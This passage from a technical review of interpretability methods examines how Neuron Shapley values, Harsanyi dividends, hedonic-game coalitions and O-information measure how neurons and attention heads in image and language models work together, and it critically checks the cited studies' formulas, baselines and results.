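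It begins with random orders. The algorithm shuffles the filters, starts from the intact network and removes them one by one, measuring the payoff after each removal. The drop caused by a filter is one sample of its contribution, and the average over many random orders approaches the Shapley value. (Removing filters in one order gives the same differences as adding them in the reverse order.)

With early truncation, the algorithm stops removing filters in a given order once accuracy falls below a threshold, and records a contribution of zero for every filter still in place. The threshold was 20% for Inception-v3. Removing about 10% of that network's filters at random is enough to push accuracy below this level, so truncation saves roughly nine tenths of the computation.

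The last way to reduce computation is to use a method for multi-armed bandit problems, named after a gambler who must find the best slot machines with as few pulls as possible. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to identify the top k filters, with k = 100, and didn't need an exact value for each one. For every filter, the algorithm keeps a running average and a confidence interval, which narrows as samples accumulate. After each round, it finds the 100th largest average and keeps sampling only the filters whose intervals contain that number, within a small tolerance, because it is still uncertain whether they belong in the top 100. It stops when no uncertain filters remain.

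Ghorbani and Zou checked the bandit method on SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters. It needed 8.7% as many samples as plain random sampling, and the two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.988. For Inception-v3, the full algorithm took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each, and conductance took 19 hours on the same machines.

Because of truncation, most of the random orders ended after fewer than 1,500 removals, so nearly every recorded contribution comes from a network with more than 90% of its filters working. This reduces the credit that filters with backups receive. Suppose, for simplicity, that a network works until 9% of its filters are gone and then fails completely. A filter without a backup, whose removal lowers performance by d, falls within the first 9% of removals in 9% of the orders, so its value is about 0.09d. If two filters back each other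 up, performance drops by d only when both are gone. Each gets credit only if both fall within the first 9% and it is the later of the two. This happens in about 0.4% of the orders (0.09² / 2), so each filter's value is about 0.004d, roughly one twenty-second of the value of the filter without a backup.

In an OR pair on its own, each neuron gets half the credit. In a large and fragile network, the two may get almost none, even though removing both does as much damage as removing one filter would if it had no backup. Sampling each order to the end instead of truncating it would not help, because it would only add differences between networks that have already failed. Neuron Shapley detects backups in principle, but a low score is still weak evidence that a filter is unimportant.

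### What Neuron Shapley found

Ghorbani and Zou computed the values for Inception-v3 on half of the ImageNet validation photographs and tested them on the other half. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. More of the top 100 filters were in the early layers than in the late ones, which may be partly because disturbing an early layer gives every later layer unfamiliar input.

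For each of four classes (carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells), the payoff was accuracy on that class, and the filters that contributed most to overall accuracy were excluded. Removing the top 40 filters for a class sharply lowered the network's ability to recognise it, while overall accuracy stayed the same. Removing filters chosen by leave-one-out ablation, weight size or response size did less damage to the class. One of the top zebra filters responds to diagonal stripes. Of two top dumbbell filters, one responds to the shape of a dumbbell and the other to people with visible arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells.

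The comparison with conductance covers four tasks.

| Task | Conductance | Neuron Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Filters to remove before ImageNet accuracy falls to chance | about 60 | 30 |
| Accuracy on "carousel" after removing 10 filters, then 20 | 64%, 40% | 20%, 8% |
| Accuracy of a face classifier after repair (84.9% before) | 88.7% | 91.7% |
| Accuracy on clean images after blocking an attack (74% before) | 53.2% | 67% |

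Neuron Shapley did better than conductance each time, but the comparison favours it somewhat. It measures the same quantity as the tests, usually accuracy, whereas conductance measures contributions to the network's output. To measure overall importance, Ghorbani and Zou averaged conductance over only 100 photographs, while Neuron Shapley drew its samples from 25,000. The carousel test used 25 images for both methods and another 25 for evaluation, so one photograph changes the result by 4 percentage points.

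The face classifier was a SqueezeNet trained to tell men from women. It was 98.0% accurate on its original test images but only 54.7% accurate on Black women in a second set that represents darker- and lighter-skinned men and women equally. Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on half of that second set as the payoff and removed the filters with the most negative values, which were lowering accuracy. On the other half, accuracy for Black women rose to 81.9%, and accuracy on the original test images fell only slightly. When they used conductance to choose the filters, they had to remove 105, many more than with Neuron Shapley, to get the smaller improvement in the table.

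The attack made unnoticeable changes to photographs so that Inception-v3 assigned them to randomly chosen classes. For this task, the payoff was the attack's success rate minus accuracy on clean images. Removing the 16 filters with the highest values lowered the success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%. Ghorbani and Zou do not present this as a full defence, because an attacker who knows which filters are gone can design a new attack. But the removal made attacks designed on other networks succeed 37% less often on average.

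They also trained a second SqueezeNet with 50% dropout on its filters. The filters' Shapley values moved closer to zero, and removing the top filters did less damage at first. Both changes fit the idea that dropout makes filters redundant. Removing the top 30 still destroyed the network's performance, so dropout had not created backups for everything. Removing the filters with the lowest values, almost half of the total, did little harm.

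Researchers have since used Shapley values in other settings. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) studies networks that learn several tasks in sequence, and ranks neurons by their Shapley values to choose which to select when capacity is limited. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats the query, key and value of one attention head as the players. These signals determine where the head attends and what it copies. Three players form only eight sets, so the exact formula is practical.

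### What a single number per neuron leaves out

The Shapley value does not distinguish the AND, OR and additive pairs of the previous section, because it averages each neuron's contribution over the orders in which the neurons can join. In the AND pair, a neuron contributes 0 when it joins first and 1 when it joins second. In the OR pair, it contributes 1 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second. In the additive pair, it contributes 0.5 both times. The average is 0.5 in every case. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025) similarly note in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-convex Games* that interactions do not appear explicitly in the original Shapley formula.

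One can recover the difference by measuring the interaction itself. The Harsanyi dividend of a set S, named after the game theorist John Harsanyi, is the part of its payoff that no smaller set inside it accounts for:

w(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), with T running over all subsets of S

The dividend of a pair is the two neurons' joint effect on the payoff when they are added, v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none), so it is +1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the additive pair. A positive dividend means that two neurons achieve more together than expected from each alone, and a negative one means that they achieve less. The dividend of three neurons is the dividend of two of them with the third working, minus the dividend of the same two with the third ablated.

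The dividends of all subsets of S add up to v(S), so they describe the whole game without losing any information. They also explain where the Shapley value loses it. In their proof that the Shapley rule is unique, Ghorbani and Zou break the payoff into elementary games. In each of these, one set R earns its dividend if all its members work, and nothing otherwise. The members of R are interchangeable, so they must share the dividend equally, and everyone else gets zero. Additivity then gives

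φ_i = Σ w(R) / |R|, summed over all sets R that contain i

A neuron's Shapley value is the sum of its own dividend and its shares of the joint dividends, so different combinations can give the same value. The sum is 0 + 1/2 for a neuron in the AND pair, 1 − 1/2 for one in the OR pair, and 1/2 + 0 for one in the additive pair, which is 1/2 in all three cases.

A dividend has a limitation of its own, which the three-neuron network illustrates. Neurons 2 and 3 are backups for each other, but their pair dividend is 0, because neither affects the output while neuron 1 is off. Their redundancy appears only in the dividend of the whole trio, which is −1. The pairwise Shapley interaction index avoids this by measuring the joint effect of i and j against every possible background S of other neurons:

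Δ_ij(S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

The index is the average of these differences, with equal total weight for each size of S:

I(i, j) = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · Δ_ij(S)

For neurons 2 and 3, the difference is 0 when neuron 1 is off and −1 when it is on, so the index is −0.5.

| Pair in the three-neuron network | Harsanyi dividend | Shapley interaction index |
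|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | −0.5 |

In a network with only two neurons, the index equals the dividend because there are no other neurons to average over. In a larger network, the index is an average across contexts, so positive and negative interactions can cancel. If two neurons act as an AND pair in one context and as an OR pair in another, their index may be zero.

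The dividend of a small set describes a network in which almost everything else is off. Inception-v3 is useless after losing a tenth of its filters at random, so if accuracy is the payoff, nearly all small sets would give about the same accuracy as no filters at all, and their dividends would be close to zero. To get informative dividends, researchers usually choose a few components as players, such as the attention heads of one layer, and leave the rest of the network intact.

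### The cost of measuring larger groups

A game with n players has 2^n sets, each with its own dividend, so eight players have 256 dividends and sixteen have 65,536. Even a single dividend requires 2^k values of v for a group of k neurons. If each value contains an independent random error of the same size, the error in the dividend is 2^(k/2) times as large, which is twice as large for a pair and 32 times as large for a group of ten.

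It takes less computation to measure only a random sample of sets and fit a model that contains just single effects and pairs. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tests how much such a model leaves out. Its players are features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions. A feature usually involves many neurons, but researchers can switch features off and measure their joint effects in the same way.

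Ma and colleagues studied three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on six tasks, including agreement between subject and verb. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one position in the text and randomly kept or removed each with equal probability, leaving everything else at that position unchanged. They measured the output for 384 of these combinations, fitted their predictive models to 256 and tested them on the other 128. The additive model has 17 coefficients, one for each feature plus a constant. Including all 120 pairs raises the number to 137. Including all triples too would raise it to 697, far more than 256 measurements can determine without further assumptions.

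In the main comparison, which used one fairly late layer per model, the additive model left only about 1.5% to 8% of the variation unexplained for a typical prompt. Its predicted rankings of new combinations had an average correlation of 0.978 with the actual rankings. Adding pair terms raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in all 18 model-task settings. Replacing the pairs with the same number of randomly chosen triples gave worse rankings. Even a small improvement in ranking can matter when choosing the best combination. The additive model's choice fell short of the best tested combination by 2.7% of the range of outcomes, and the pairwise model's choice by 0.5%.

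These percentages depend on what one removes and where. When Ma and colleagues halved the size of each removal, the unexplained part shrank in eight of nine cases, as expected of a smooth function, which is closer to linear over short distances. The unexplained part was usually larger in earlier layers. For a copying task in Mistral-7B, it was 17.7% at layer 8 and 2.0% at layer 24. Part of the reason is that fewer nonlinear layers remain after layer 24, and the additive model would be exact if everything after the chosen layer were linear. Random rotations of the same 16 directions showed much the same trend.

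Joint effects were much larger when the researchers added features from outside than when they removed features already present. They took 16 published directions that are supposed to improve Llama-3.1 8B's answers to exam questions, each in a different layer, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions. On new combinations, the additive model left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and the pairwise model left 39%. The pairwise model also raised the ranking correlation from 0.587 to 0.779. The remaining variation may come partly from larger groups and partly from error in fitting the coefficients, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

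*ProxySPEX* (2025) looks for a small number of important interactions of any size, not just pairs. In one experiment, the players were attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the payoff was accuracy on exam questions. Using interactions to choose heads produced better pruned models than two baselines did, one of them an additive regression. The share of interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, was markedly higher in deeper layers.

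This may not contradict Ma and colleagues' finding that joint effects usually shrink with depth, because the experiments differed. Ma and colleagues removed a few features at a single position in the text, while the *ProxySPEX* experiment removed whole heads and measured accuracy, which has a threshold that can itself create interactions. Until someone runs both kinds of removal with the same payoff, we can't say in general where in a language model interactions are strongest.

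### Dividends among attention heads

In *Cooperative or Competitive?*, Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct use of dividends inside language models. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 models. In each layer, they combined the attention heads into eight groups that share certain internal signals, and treated each group as one player. This left 256 sets per layer, few enough to measure them all. The payoff was the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. They ablated a head by making it attend equally to every position, so that it could no longer select information, instead of setting its output to zero.

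A few combinations in each layer had large positive dividends, most had dividends near zero, and some had negative ones. Qu and colleagues interpret positive dividends as cooperation and negative ones as competition. But redundancy also produces negative dividends, as in the OR pair, so this interpretation is too narrow. To show competition, one would have to find a head that lowers the payoff when it joins others.

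They then used the dividends to decide which attention heads to modify. In each layer, their method leaves the combination of heads with the largest dividend unchanged. In the other heads, it reduces the attention on any position after the first that receives an unusually large share, and spreads the difference over the remaining positions. For Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 77.0% on eight text classification tasks, and from 81.8% to 83.5% on six multiple-choice tasks. Much of the gain in text classification came from one task, sorting questions by type, where accuracy rose from 11.6% to 43.8%. When they modified every head, the multiple-choice results were worse than the unmodified model's.

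Sparing some heads therefore matters, but Qu and colleagues don't report results for sparing the same number of heads at random, or the heads with the highest single scores, so it is hard to tell how much the dividends themselves contribute. They also report that the sum of all dividends in a layer increased greatly after the change, which they take as a sign of more cooperation. But by the efficiency property, the dividends of all sets add up to the payoff of the full set, so a larger total indicates better performance without showing how much of it comes from heads working together.

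Some studies use the terms of game theory for payoffs unrelated to performance under ablation. *Multi-Head Attention Is a Multi-Player Game* (2026) treats attention heads as players that compete for credit during training, and measures the interaction between two heads by how closely training links them. Dividends can't be calculated from the matrix of these pairwise interactions, because it doesn't contain payoffs for sets of heads.

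Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, computes dividends, but with an unusual payoff. The paper's theory treats each head as an agent that minimises its free energy, roughly a measure of how badly the agent's internal model fits its input. The energy of a group of heads is the sum of their dividends. Bouchaffra argues that the heads settle near an equilibrium, in which none could gain much by changing its behaviour alone, and that removing heads with low Shapley values disturbs this equilibrium only slightly. This argument bounds the change in free energy but not the loss in the model's accuracy, and the experiments do not test whether the heads are near an equilibrium.

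To make the calculation feasible, Bouchaffra assumes, among other things, that each head's input fully determines its output. A group's payoff then reduces to the joint entropy of its heads' outputs, although the derivation gives the negative of this entropy, which matches the signs of the reported results. A head's output here is the list of positions that receive its strongest attention. The payoff uses neither ablation nor correct answers, so the dividends describe how much the heads' attention patterns overlap, not what the heads achieve together. A pair's dividend is the mutual information between the two heads' outputs, which is never negative.

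Bouchaffra estimated these entropies from 500 school mathematics problems, using the first layer of GPT-2 and of BERT, an older language model. Every dividend for a group of three heads was negative, both in these models and in a third, TinyLlama. Bouchaffra interprets this as redundancy within the groups, but it may simply result from estimating entropy from only 500 examples. If a head produces a different output on each of the 500 problems, its estimated entropy is the natural logarithm of 500, or 6.215, whatever the head does. No larger value is possible with 500 examples, so any pair or trio of such heads also has an estimated entropy of 6.215. Every pair then has a dividend of 6.215 + 6.215 − 6.215 = 6.215, and every trio has one of −6.215.

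The pair values that Bouchaffra reports for BERT are almost all 6.215. One trio in GPT-2 has a dividend of −5.403, and it includes a head with lower entropy than the others. The formula gives this dividend if that head's entropy is about 5.4 and all combinations have reached the limit. Three heads with unrelated outputs would also produce these dividends if those outputs varied enough. The experiment therefore can't establish redundancy in these layers without many more examples or a coarser description of the outputs.

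In the pruning experiment, Bouchaffra scored each GPT-2 head by its own entropy plus half the sum of its mutual information with the other heads in its layer, then removed the heads with the lowest scores. The score did not use the dividends for three heads. Removing 20% of the heads this way raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing 20% at random raised it to about 38.0. At rates of up to 12%, random pruning sometimes did better. The paper does not compare the method with leave-one-out ablation or any other score. The score also rises when a head shares more information with others, so it tends to keep heads that have duplicates, which a network can most easily do without.

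## How can the neurons of a layer be sorted into groups that work together?

Interaction scores describe pairs of neurons, but they don't show how to divide a whole layer into groups. Hedonic Neurons, a method by Chowdhury and colleagues, sorts the roughly 14,000 neurons of a language model's MLP layer into separate coalitions. It takes its rules from hedonic games, a part of game theory that studies how players form groups when each player cares who else is in their group.

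### Stable groups in hedonic games

In a hedonic game, each player ranks all the groups it could join, and the outcome is a partition, which places every player in exactly one group. Students who form study groups play such a game if each cares only about who is in their own group. Unlike the games to which the Shapley value applies, a hedonic game has no jointly earned payoff to divide among the players.

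Suppose Ann and Bob are in different groups and both would rather work together. They form a blocking coalition, a set of players who would all be better off in a group of their own than in their current groups. A partition with no blocking coalition is called core stable.

Nobody can check this exactly for a layer of neurons, because each of n players can belong to 2^(n−1) different groups. Sliwinski and Zick (2017), in *Learning Hedonic Games*, therefore introduced PAC stability, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A partition π is ε-PAC stable if a randomly drawn group S rarely blocks it:

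Pr(S blocks π) ≤ ε, with S drawn from a distribution D

The algorithm receives only a sample of groups from D and must find such a partition with probability at least 1 − δ. *Forming Probably Stable Communities with Limited Interactions* (2018) defines the task so that the algorithm must succeed for every possible D. The partition only has to be stable with respect to the D that supplied the sample, so a blocking coalition that D never produces doesn't count against it.

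Some kinds of hedonic game don't allow this. *PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games* (2023) proves that two such games can look identical on every group that D produces, even though no single answer is correct for both. Chowdhury and colleagues use top-responsive games, which do allow it. In a top-responsive game, a player judges a group only by its best partners there, called its choice set. If two groups give the same choice set, the player prefers the smaller one.

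### Two affinities between neurons

The method uses a number, the affinity φ(i, j) of two neurons, in place of preferences, which neurons don't have. Chowdhury and colleagues compare two ways to compute this affinity.

Orthogonal co-activation is high for neurons that are active on the same inputs but write different things into the model's signal:

φ(i, j) = (1 − |cos(W_i, W_j)|) · ρ(a_i, a_j)

Here W_i is the list of neuron i's output weights, a_i is its activation and ρ is the correlation across inputs. The cosine is 0 for perpendicular lists of weights and 1 for lists that point the same way. A cosine of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.8 give an affinity of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, while two exact copies have an affinity of 0. This affinity doesn't measure a joint effect, because it uses no ablation. The earlier XOR pair would also have an affinity of 0, since its neurons are active independently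 of each other.

Pairwise ablation synergy does measure a joint effect, but with an unusual kind of ablation. The researchers first fine-tune each model with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small corrections to them. To ablate a neuron, they undo the correction to its weights. The result shows what fine-tuning added through that neuron, which may be much less than the neuron's whole contribution. With ℓ for the intact model's score and ℓ₋ᵢ for its score without neuron i, the published formula is

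φ(i, j) = average over inputs of [ ℓ − ℓ₋ᵢ − ℓ₋ⱼ + ℓ₋ᵢⱼ ]

The score ℓ is local to the layer. The researchers copy the weights that turn the model's final signal into a relevance score and apply them to the signal leaving the MLP block under study.

A layer of 14,000 neurons has about 98 million pairs, too many to ablate one by one. The researchers therefore approximate the affinity with a second derivative:

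φ(i, j) ≈ average over inputs of [ ∂²ℓ/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ · Δaᵢ · Δaⱼ ]

where Δaᵢ is the change that fine-tuning made to neuron i's activation. The derivative measures how much neuron i's influence on the score changes as neuron j's activation changes. If the score were the product a₁ · a₂, the derivative would be 1 and the approximation would be exact. For AND and OR pairs built from ReLUs it is 0, because their outputs follow straight lines around the point where both neurons are active. The approximation can therefore miss joint effects that full ablation would show.

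### The Top-Cover algorithm

A neuron's utility in a group is its average affinity with its k best partners there, and Chowdhury and colleagues use k = 3. They form the groups with a version of the Top-Cover algorithm. *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (2012) describes the original algorithm, for games in which every player's preferences are known. It draws an arrow from each player to every member of that player's choice set, then finds the smallest set of players reachable from some player by following arrows. That set becomes a coalition and leaves the game, and the algorithm repeats with the remaining players.

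For neurons, the algorithm samples random groups of 2 to 10. For each neuron, it finds the sampled group in which that neuron's utility is highest and draws arrows from the neuron to its three best partners in that group. It then looks for a set of neurons that are all connected to one another by arrows, with no arrow leading out of the set, and makes this set a coalition.

Take four neurons with the following affinities, and let k = 1 to keep the example small.

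| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | – | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.9 | – | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | – | 0.3 |
| Neuron 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – |

If the sample contains every pair, the arrows run from 1 to 2, from 2 to 1, from 3 to 2 and from 4 to 3. No arrow leaves the set {1, 2}, so it becomes the first coalition. The remaining neurons, 3 and 4, form the second. Neuron 3 would have a higher utility with neuron 2 (0.6 instead of 0.3), but neuron 2's utility would fall from 0.9 to 0.6, so {2, 3} doesn't block the partition.

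Now suppose that no group in the sample contains both 1 and 2. The arrows from 1 and 2 then both lead to 3. Neuron 3's best partner is still 2, so the algorithm forms {2, 3} first and then {1, 4}. The pair {1, 2} blocks this partition, since neuron 1 would rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and neuron 2 from 0.6 to 0.9. The partition still counts as PAC stable if D never draws 1 and 2 together.

Missing pairs are common at full scale. Chowdhury and colleagues drew 800,000 groups with ε and δ both set to 0.1. If every neuron is equally likely to enter a group, a neuron shares at least one of those groups with only about 14% of the other neurons. According to their preprint, the guarantee needs on the order of (n²/ε) · log(n/δ) samples, which is about 23 billion for 14,000 neurons if the unstated constant is 1.

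The requirement is also weak. Suppose each member of a random group independently has a 50% chance of being better off in it than in its present coalition. A group of s neurons then blocks with probability 1/2^s. The average over sizes from 2 to 10 is about 5.5%, below the 10% that ε allows. A partition could therefore meet the requirement without reflecting much about how the network works.

The proof that the guarantee applies also uses a different utility than the algorithm does. The proof adds up the affinities of the best partners, while the algorithm averages them. If a neuron has one partner with affinity 0.9 and gains a second with affinity 0.1, the sum rises to 1.0 but the average falls to 0.5. A neuron's average is never higher in a larger group than in a pair with its best partner. Evidence for the groups therefore has to come from experiments.

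### Results in language models

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, changing only the MLP blocks of layers 7 to 14. Each model received a search query and a passage and produced one number. In one task, this number was the passage's relevance to the query. The other two tasks used simpler quantities, the share of the query's words that occur in the passage and how often those words occur relative to the passage's length. The researchers trained the models on MS MARCO, a large collection of web searches, and tested them on queries from the TREC competitions of 2019 and 2020.

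They compared their coalitions with random groups of the same sizes and with clusters from k-means and hierarchical clustering, which both group neurons with similar activations. The table gives results for the relevance task, averaged over the three models.

| Grouping method | Average interaction per pair | Loss of ranking quality after ablating one group | R² when predicting relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
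| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| K-means | −0.15 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Hierarchical clustering | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Hedonic, co-activation | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Hedonic, ablation | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.47 |

Across all tasks, Chowdhury and colleagues report that their coalitions beat k-means by 0.29 on the average interaction per pair, and by 0.49 on the ratio of a group's summed interactions to the sum of its members' single effects. They describe these as gains over the strongest baseline, but random groups did better than k-means on both measures. The ablation method beats random groups by about 0.13 and 0.38. It should do well on these measures anyway, because it chooses groups for high values of the same interaction. Coalitions formed by co-activation are a fairer test, and they beat random groups by only about 0.05 per pair.

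The ablation results are more independent of how the groups were chosen. Undoing fine-tuning in one hedonic coalition did three to five times as much damage on the new queries as undoing it in one cluster. Damage to relevance is measured by the drop in NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages are near the top of the first ten. Fine-tuning had raised this score from 0.18 to about 0.75, and undoing it in one coalition lowered the score by an average of 0.16, more than a quarter of the gain. Each layer has about 500 coalitions with more than one member, and the published description doesn't specify whether the average covers all of them or a selection. If it covers all of them, their effects can't simply add up, and many coalitions must each be needed for the same gain. If it covers a selection, the average is weaker evidence about the typical coalition. The printed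 damage formula also uses the symbol for the layer-local score, so it isn't clear that the loss refers to the model's final output.

The last column of the table gives the R² of a linear regression on the groups' average activations, which is the share of variation that the regression explains. It rose from about 0.20 with clusters to between 0.43 and 0.47 with coalitions for two of the tasks, and to 0.42 for the third. This shows that the coalitions' activations carry information about the task, but not that the model uses it.

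The two word-counting tasks are weaker evidence than the relevance task, because some of the models had hardly learned them. The share of query words in a passage lies between 0 and 1, so a program that always answers 0.5 has a mean squared error of at most 0.25. After fine-tuning, the error was 0.05 for Pythia, 0.52 for LLaMA and 10.94 for Mistral. A group of neurons can still affect Mistral's answers, but it can't be part of a successful computation of the share of query words.

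All these tasks produce a score rather than a class. The published version adds a classifier, a small network without attention that recognises handwritten digits with 98.8% accuracy. Here the players are the 256 entries of the signal between its blocks. Ablating one coalition of about eight entries lowered accuracy by 0.91 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for hierarchical clusters and 0.18 for random groups. Of the 128 images on which each coalition was most active, an average of 86% showed the same digit, compared with 52% for hierarchical clusters. For coalitions in a network trained on shuffled labels, the figure was only 23%, so the coalitions reflect something the original network learned from the labels. Some coalitions responded to a shape that several digits share, such as the loop in 0 and 8.

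### Which pairs get a high affinity?

The preprint and the published paper define ablation affinity with opposite signs. The September 2025 preprint puts a minus sign in front of the formula, so neurons that can replace each other have high affinity. The version presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, drops the minus sign, so neurons that depend on each other have high affinity. Both versions describe positive values as synergy, and their result tables are the same.

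The results were probably computed with the published sign. The preprint's evaluation formula has the opposite sign to its affinity formula, so groups chosen with the printed affinity should have scored low, but the preprint's groups scored highest. However, the published text still describes a positive value as meaning that joint ablation changes the score "more than additively", which is true of an OR pair but not of an AND pair.

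Comparing the damage from removing one neuron with the damage from removing its whole group could show which kind of group the method finds. If the neurons all depend on each other, removing one does as much damage as removing the whole group, but if they are backups for each other, removing one does almost none. Chowdhury and colleagues report the damage from removing whole groups but don't make this comparison.

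With a relevance score, the sign also depends on whether a pair raises or lowers the score. For example, two neurons might lower the score by 1 when both work and have no effect otherwise.

| Pair | Affinity in the preprint | Affinity in the published version |
|---|---|---|
| AND, raises the score | −1 | +1 |
| OR, raises the score | +1 | −1 |
| AND, lowers the score | +1 | −1 |
| OR, lowers the score | −1 | +1 |

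The model should lower the score of an irrelevant passage, so neurons that lower the score matter as much as those that raise it. Even with the published sign, a high affinity can therefore come from two neurons that substitute for each other in lowering the score. Measuring performance instead of the raw score would avoid this ambiguity.

There is a more basic problem with the ablation affinity. Taken literally, both formulas give zero for every pair. The neurons of one layer don't feed into each other, and the output of an MLP block is the sum of their separate outputs, as *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it. The layer-local score is a weighted sum of that output plus terms that don't depend on the layer's neurons:

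ℓ = constant + c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + c₃a₃ + …

Undoing the fine-tuning of neuron 1 changes only neuron 1's term, whatever happens to neuron 2, so the joint effect and the second derivative are both zero.

Chowdhury and colleagues report nonzero interactions, so their calculation must differ from the printed definition. It may include the normalisation step that such models usually apply before the final score. Neurons would then affect one another because they share a scaling factor, which has little to do with later layers combining their outputs. Others can check this using the released code. Until someone does, the co-activation results are easier to interpret, because they don't depend on ablation to form the groups. Those coalitions also did at least twice as much damage as clusters.

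### Working one layer at a time

A layer-local score shows what a layer contributes before later layers change it, but it can't capture AND and OR combinations of the layer's neurons, because those arise in later layers. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that the method leaves out attention and interactions among three or more neurons.

Pair scores taken from the intact model can miss groups even when they are based on the final output. In the three-neuron network of the previous section, the output requires neuron 1 and at least one of neurons 2 and 3. The published affinity between neurons 1 and 2 is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, because neuron 3 can replace neuron 2. The affinity between 1 and 3 is also 0, and between 2 and 3 it is −1. No pair has a positive value, although neuron 1 can't affect the output without one of the others. The Shapley interaction index gives 0.5 for neurons 1 and 2 because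 it also counts cases in which neuron 3 is off.

The choice of ablation could also change the groups. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with ones from other inputs. It also found that more than one group of neurons can be sufficient for the same answer. If those groups share neurons, a partition can't represent them all, because it assigns each neuron to only one coalition. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that future work allow coalitions to overlap.

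To follow coalitions from one layer to the next, they calculate how strongly a coalition C could influence a coalition C′ in the next layer:

M(C, C′) = 1/(|C| · |C′|) · Σ_p Σ_q ( |W_up[q, p]| + |W_gate[q, p]| ) · A_p

Here p runs over the entries of the signal to which C contributes, and q over the neurons of C′. W_up and W_gate are the weights through which those neurons receive the signal, and A_p is the average size of entry p. An algorithm then pairs the coalitions of the two layers to maximize the total of M. For each pair, the researchers calculate the share of C's output that goes to C′ and the share of C′'s input that comes from C. If both are high, the coalition persists. If only the input share is high, it splits, and if only the output share is high, it merges with others. If both are low, it vanishes.

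Depending on the model, task and layer, 47% to 78% of coalitions vanished at the next layer, 17% to 51% split and 1% to 12% persisted. Almost none merged. The researchers conclude that deeper MLP layers mainly filter and refine features. But a coalition that vanishes by this measure may still be in use. The researchers count a share below 10% as low, and a coalition that spread its output evenly over 500 coalitions would send only 0.2% to each. They also point out that a coalition's output can bypass the next layer and affect a later one.

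Shilov and colleagues found groups of neurons that span several layers, so sorting each layer separately would split them up. One group, involved in adding the plural -s, has nine neurons in seven layers. Another, involved in choosing between "there is" and "there are", has nine neurons, each in a different layer.

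## How can shared information show which neurons work together on the label?

Hedonic Neurons compares neurons two at a time, and neither of its affinities uses the correct label. An information measure can score a whole group of neurons together with the label, without ablation. *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance* (Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia, 2022) proposes scoring groups this way with O-information, which is negative when synergy dominates and positive when redundancy dominates.

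### One number for a whole group

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, introduced O-information and tried it out on the harmonies of Baroque music. For a set Z of n variables, it is

Ω(Z) = (n − 2) · H(Z) + Σ_j [ H(Z_j) − H(Z without Z_j) ]

Here H(Z) is the joint entropy of all the variables, H(Z_j) is the entropy of one of them, and the last term is the joint entropy of the others. For a group of k neurons and the label, n is k + 1.

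The table shows the formula's results for the earlier XOR pair with its label, and for two neurons that are both copies of a one-bit label.

| Entropy in bits | XOR | Three copies of one bit |
|---|---|---|
| All three variables together | 2 | 1 |
| Each variable alone | 1 | 1 |
| Each pair of variables | 2 | 1 |
| O-information | 2 + 3 · (1 − 2) = −1 | 1 + 3 · (1 − 1) = +1 |

For n two-state variables, the score can range from −(n − 2) to n − 2. Rosas and colleagues prove that the score reaches its maximum only when all n variables are copies of one fair coin flip, and its minimum only when they form an n-way XOR, in which all variables but one are independent fair coin flips and the last is 1 when an odd number of the others are 1. One can't directly compare the scores of groups of different sizes, because −2 is the lowest possible score for four variables, while the score for ten can go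 down to −8.

If a system consists of independent parts, their O-information scores add up. An XOR trio next to an unrelated trio of copies scores −1 + 1 = 0, the same as six unrelated variables. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) therefore describes O-information as a net balance, which does not separate synergy from redundancy.

Any two variables have an O-information of zero, however closely they are related. If neuron 1 always matches the label and neuron 2 is random, the O-information of the two neurons and the label is also zero. O-information therefore describes how a group holds its information, and a neuron that carries the label by itself contributes nothing to it.

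### How to search a layer

Clauw and colleagues trained 20 networks on the MNIST handwritten digits, with the same design but different random seeds. Each network had three hidden layers of 20 neurons and reached at least 96% accuracy. The researchers recorded each neuron's pre-activation, the weighted sum before the ReLU, on the 10,000 test images. They avoided the ReLU outputs because the many zeros cause problems in the entropy calculation. But the ReLU turns both −5 and −1 into zero, so the score can include differences that the rest of the network never receives.

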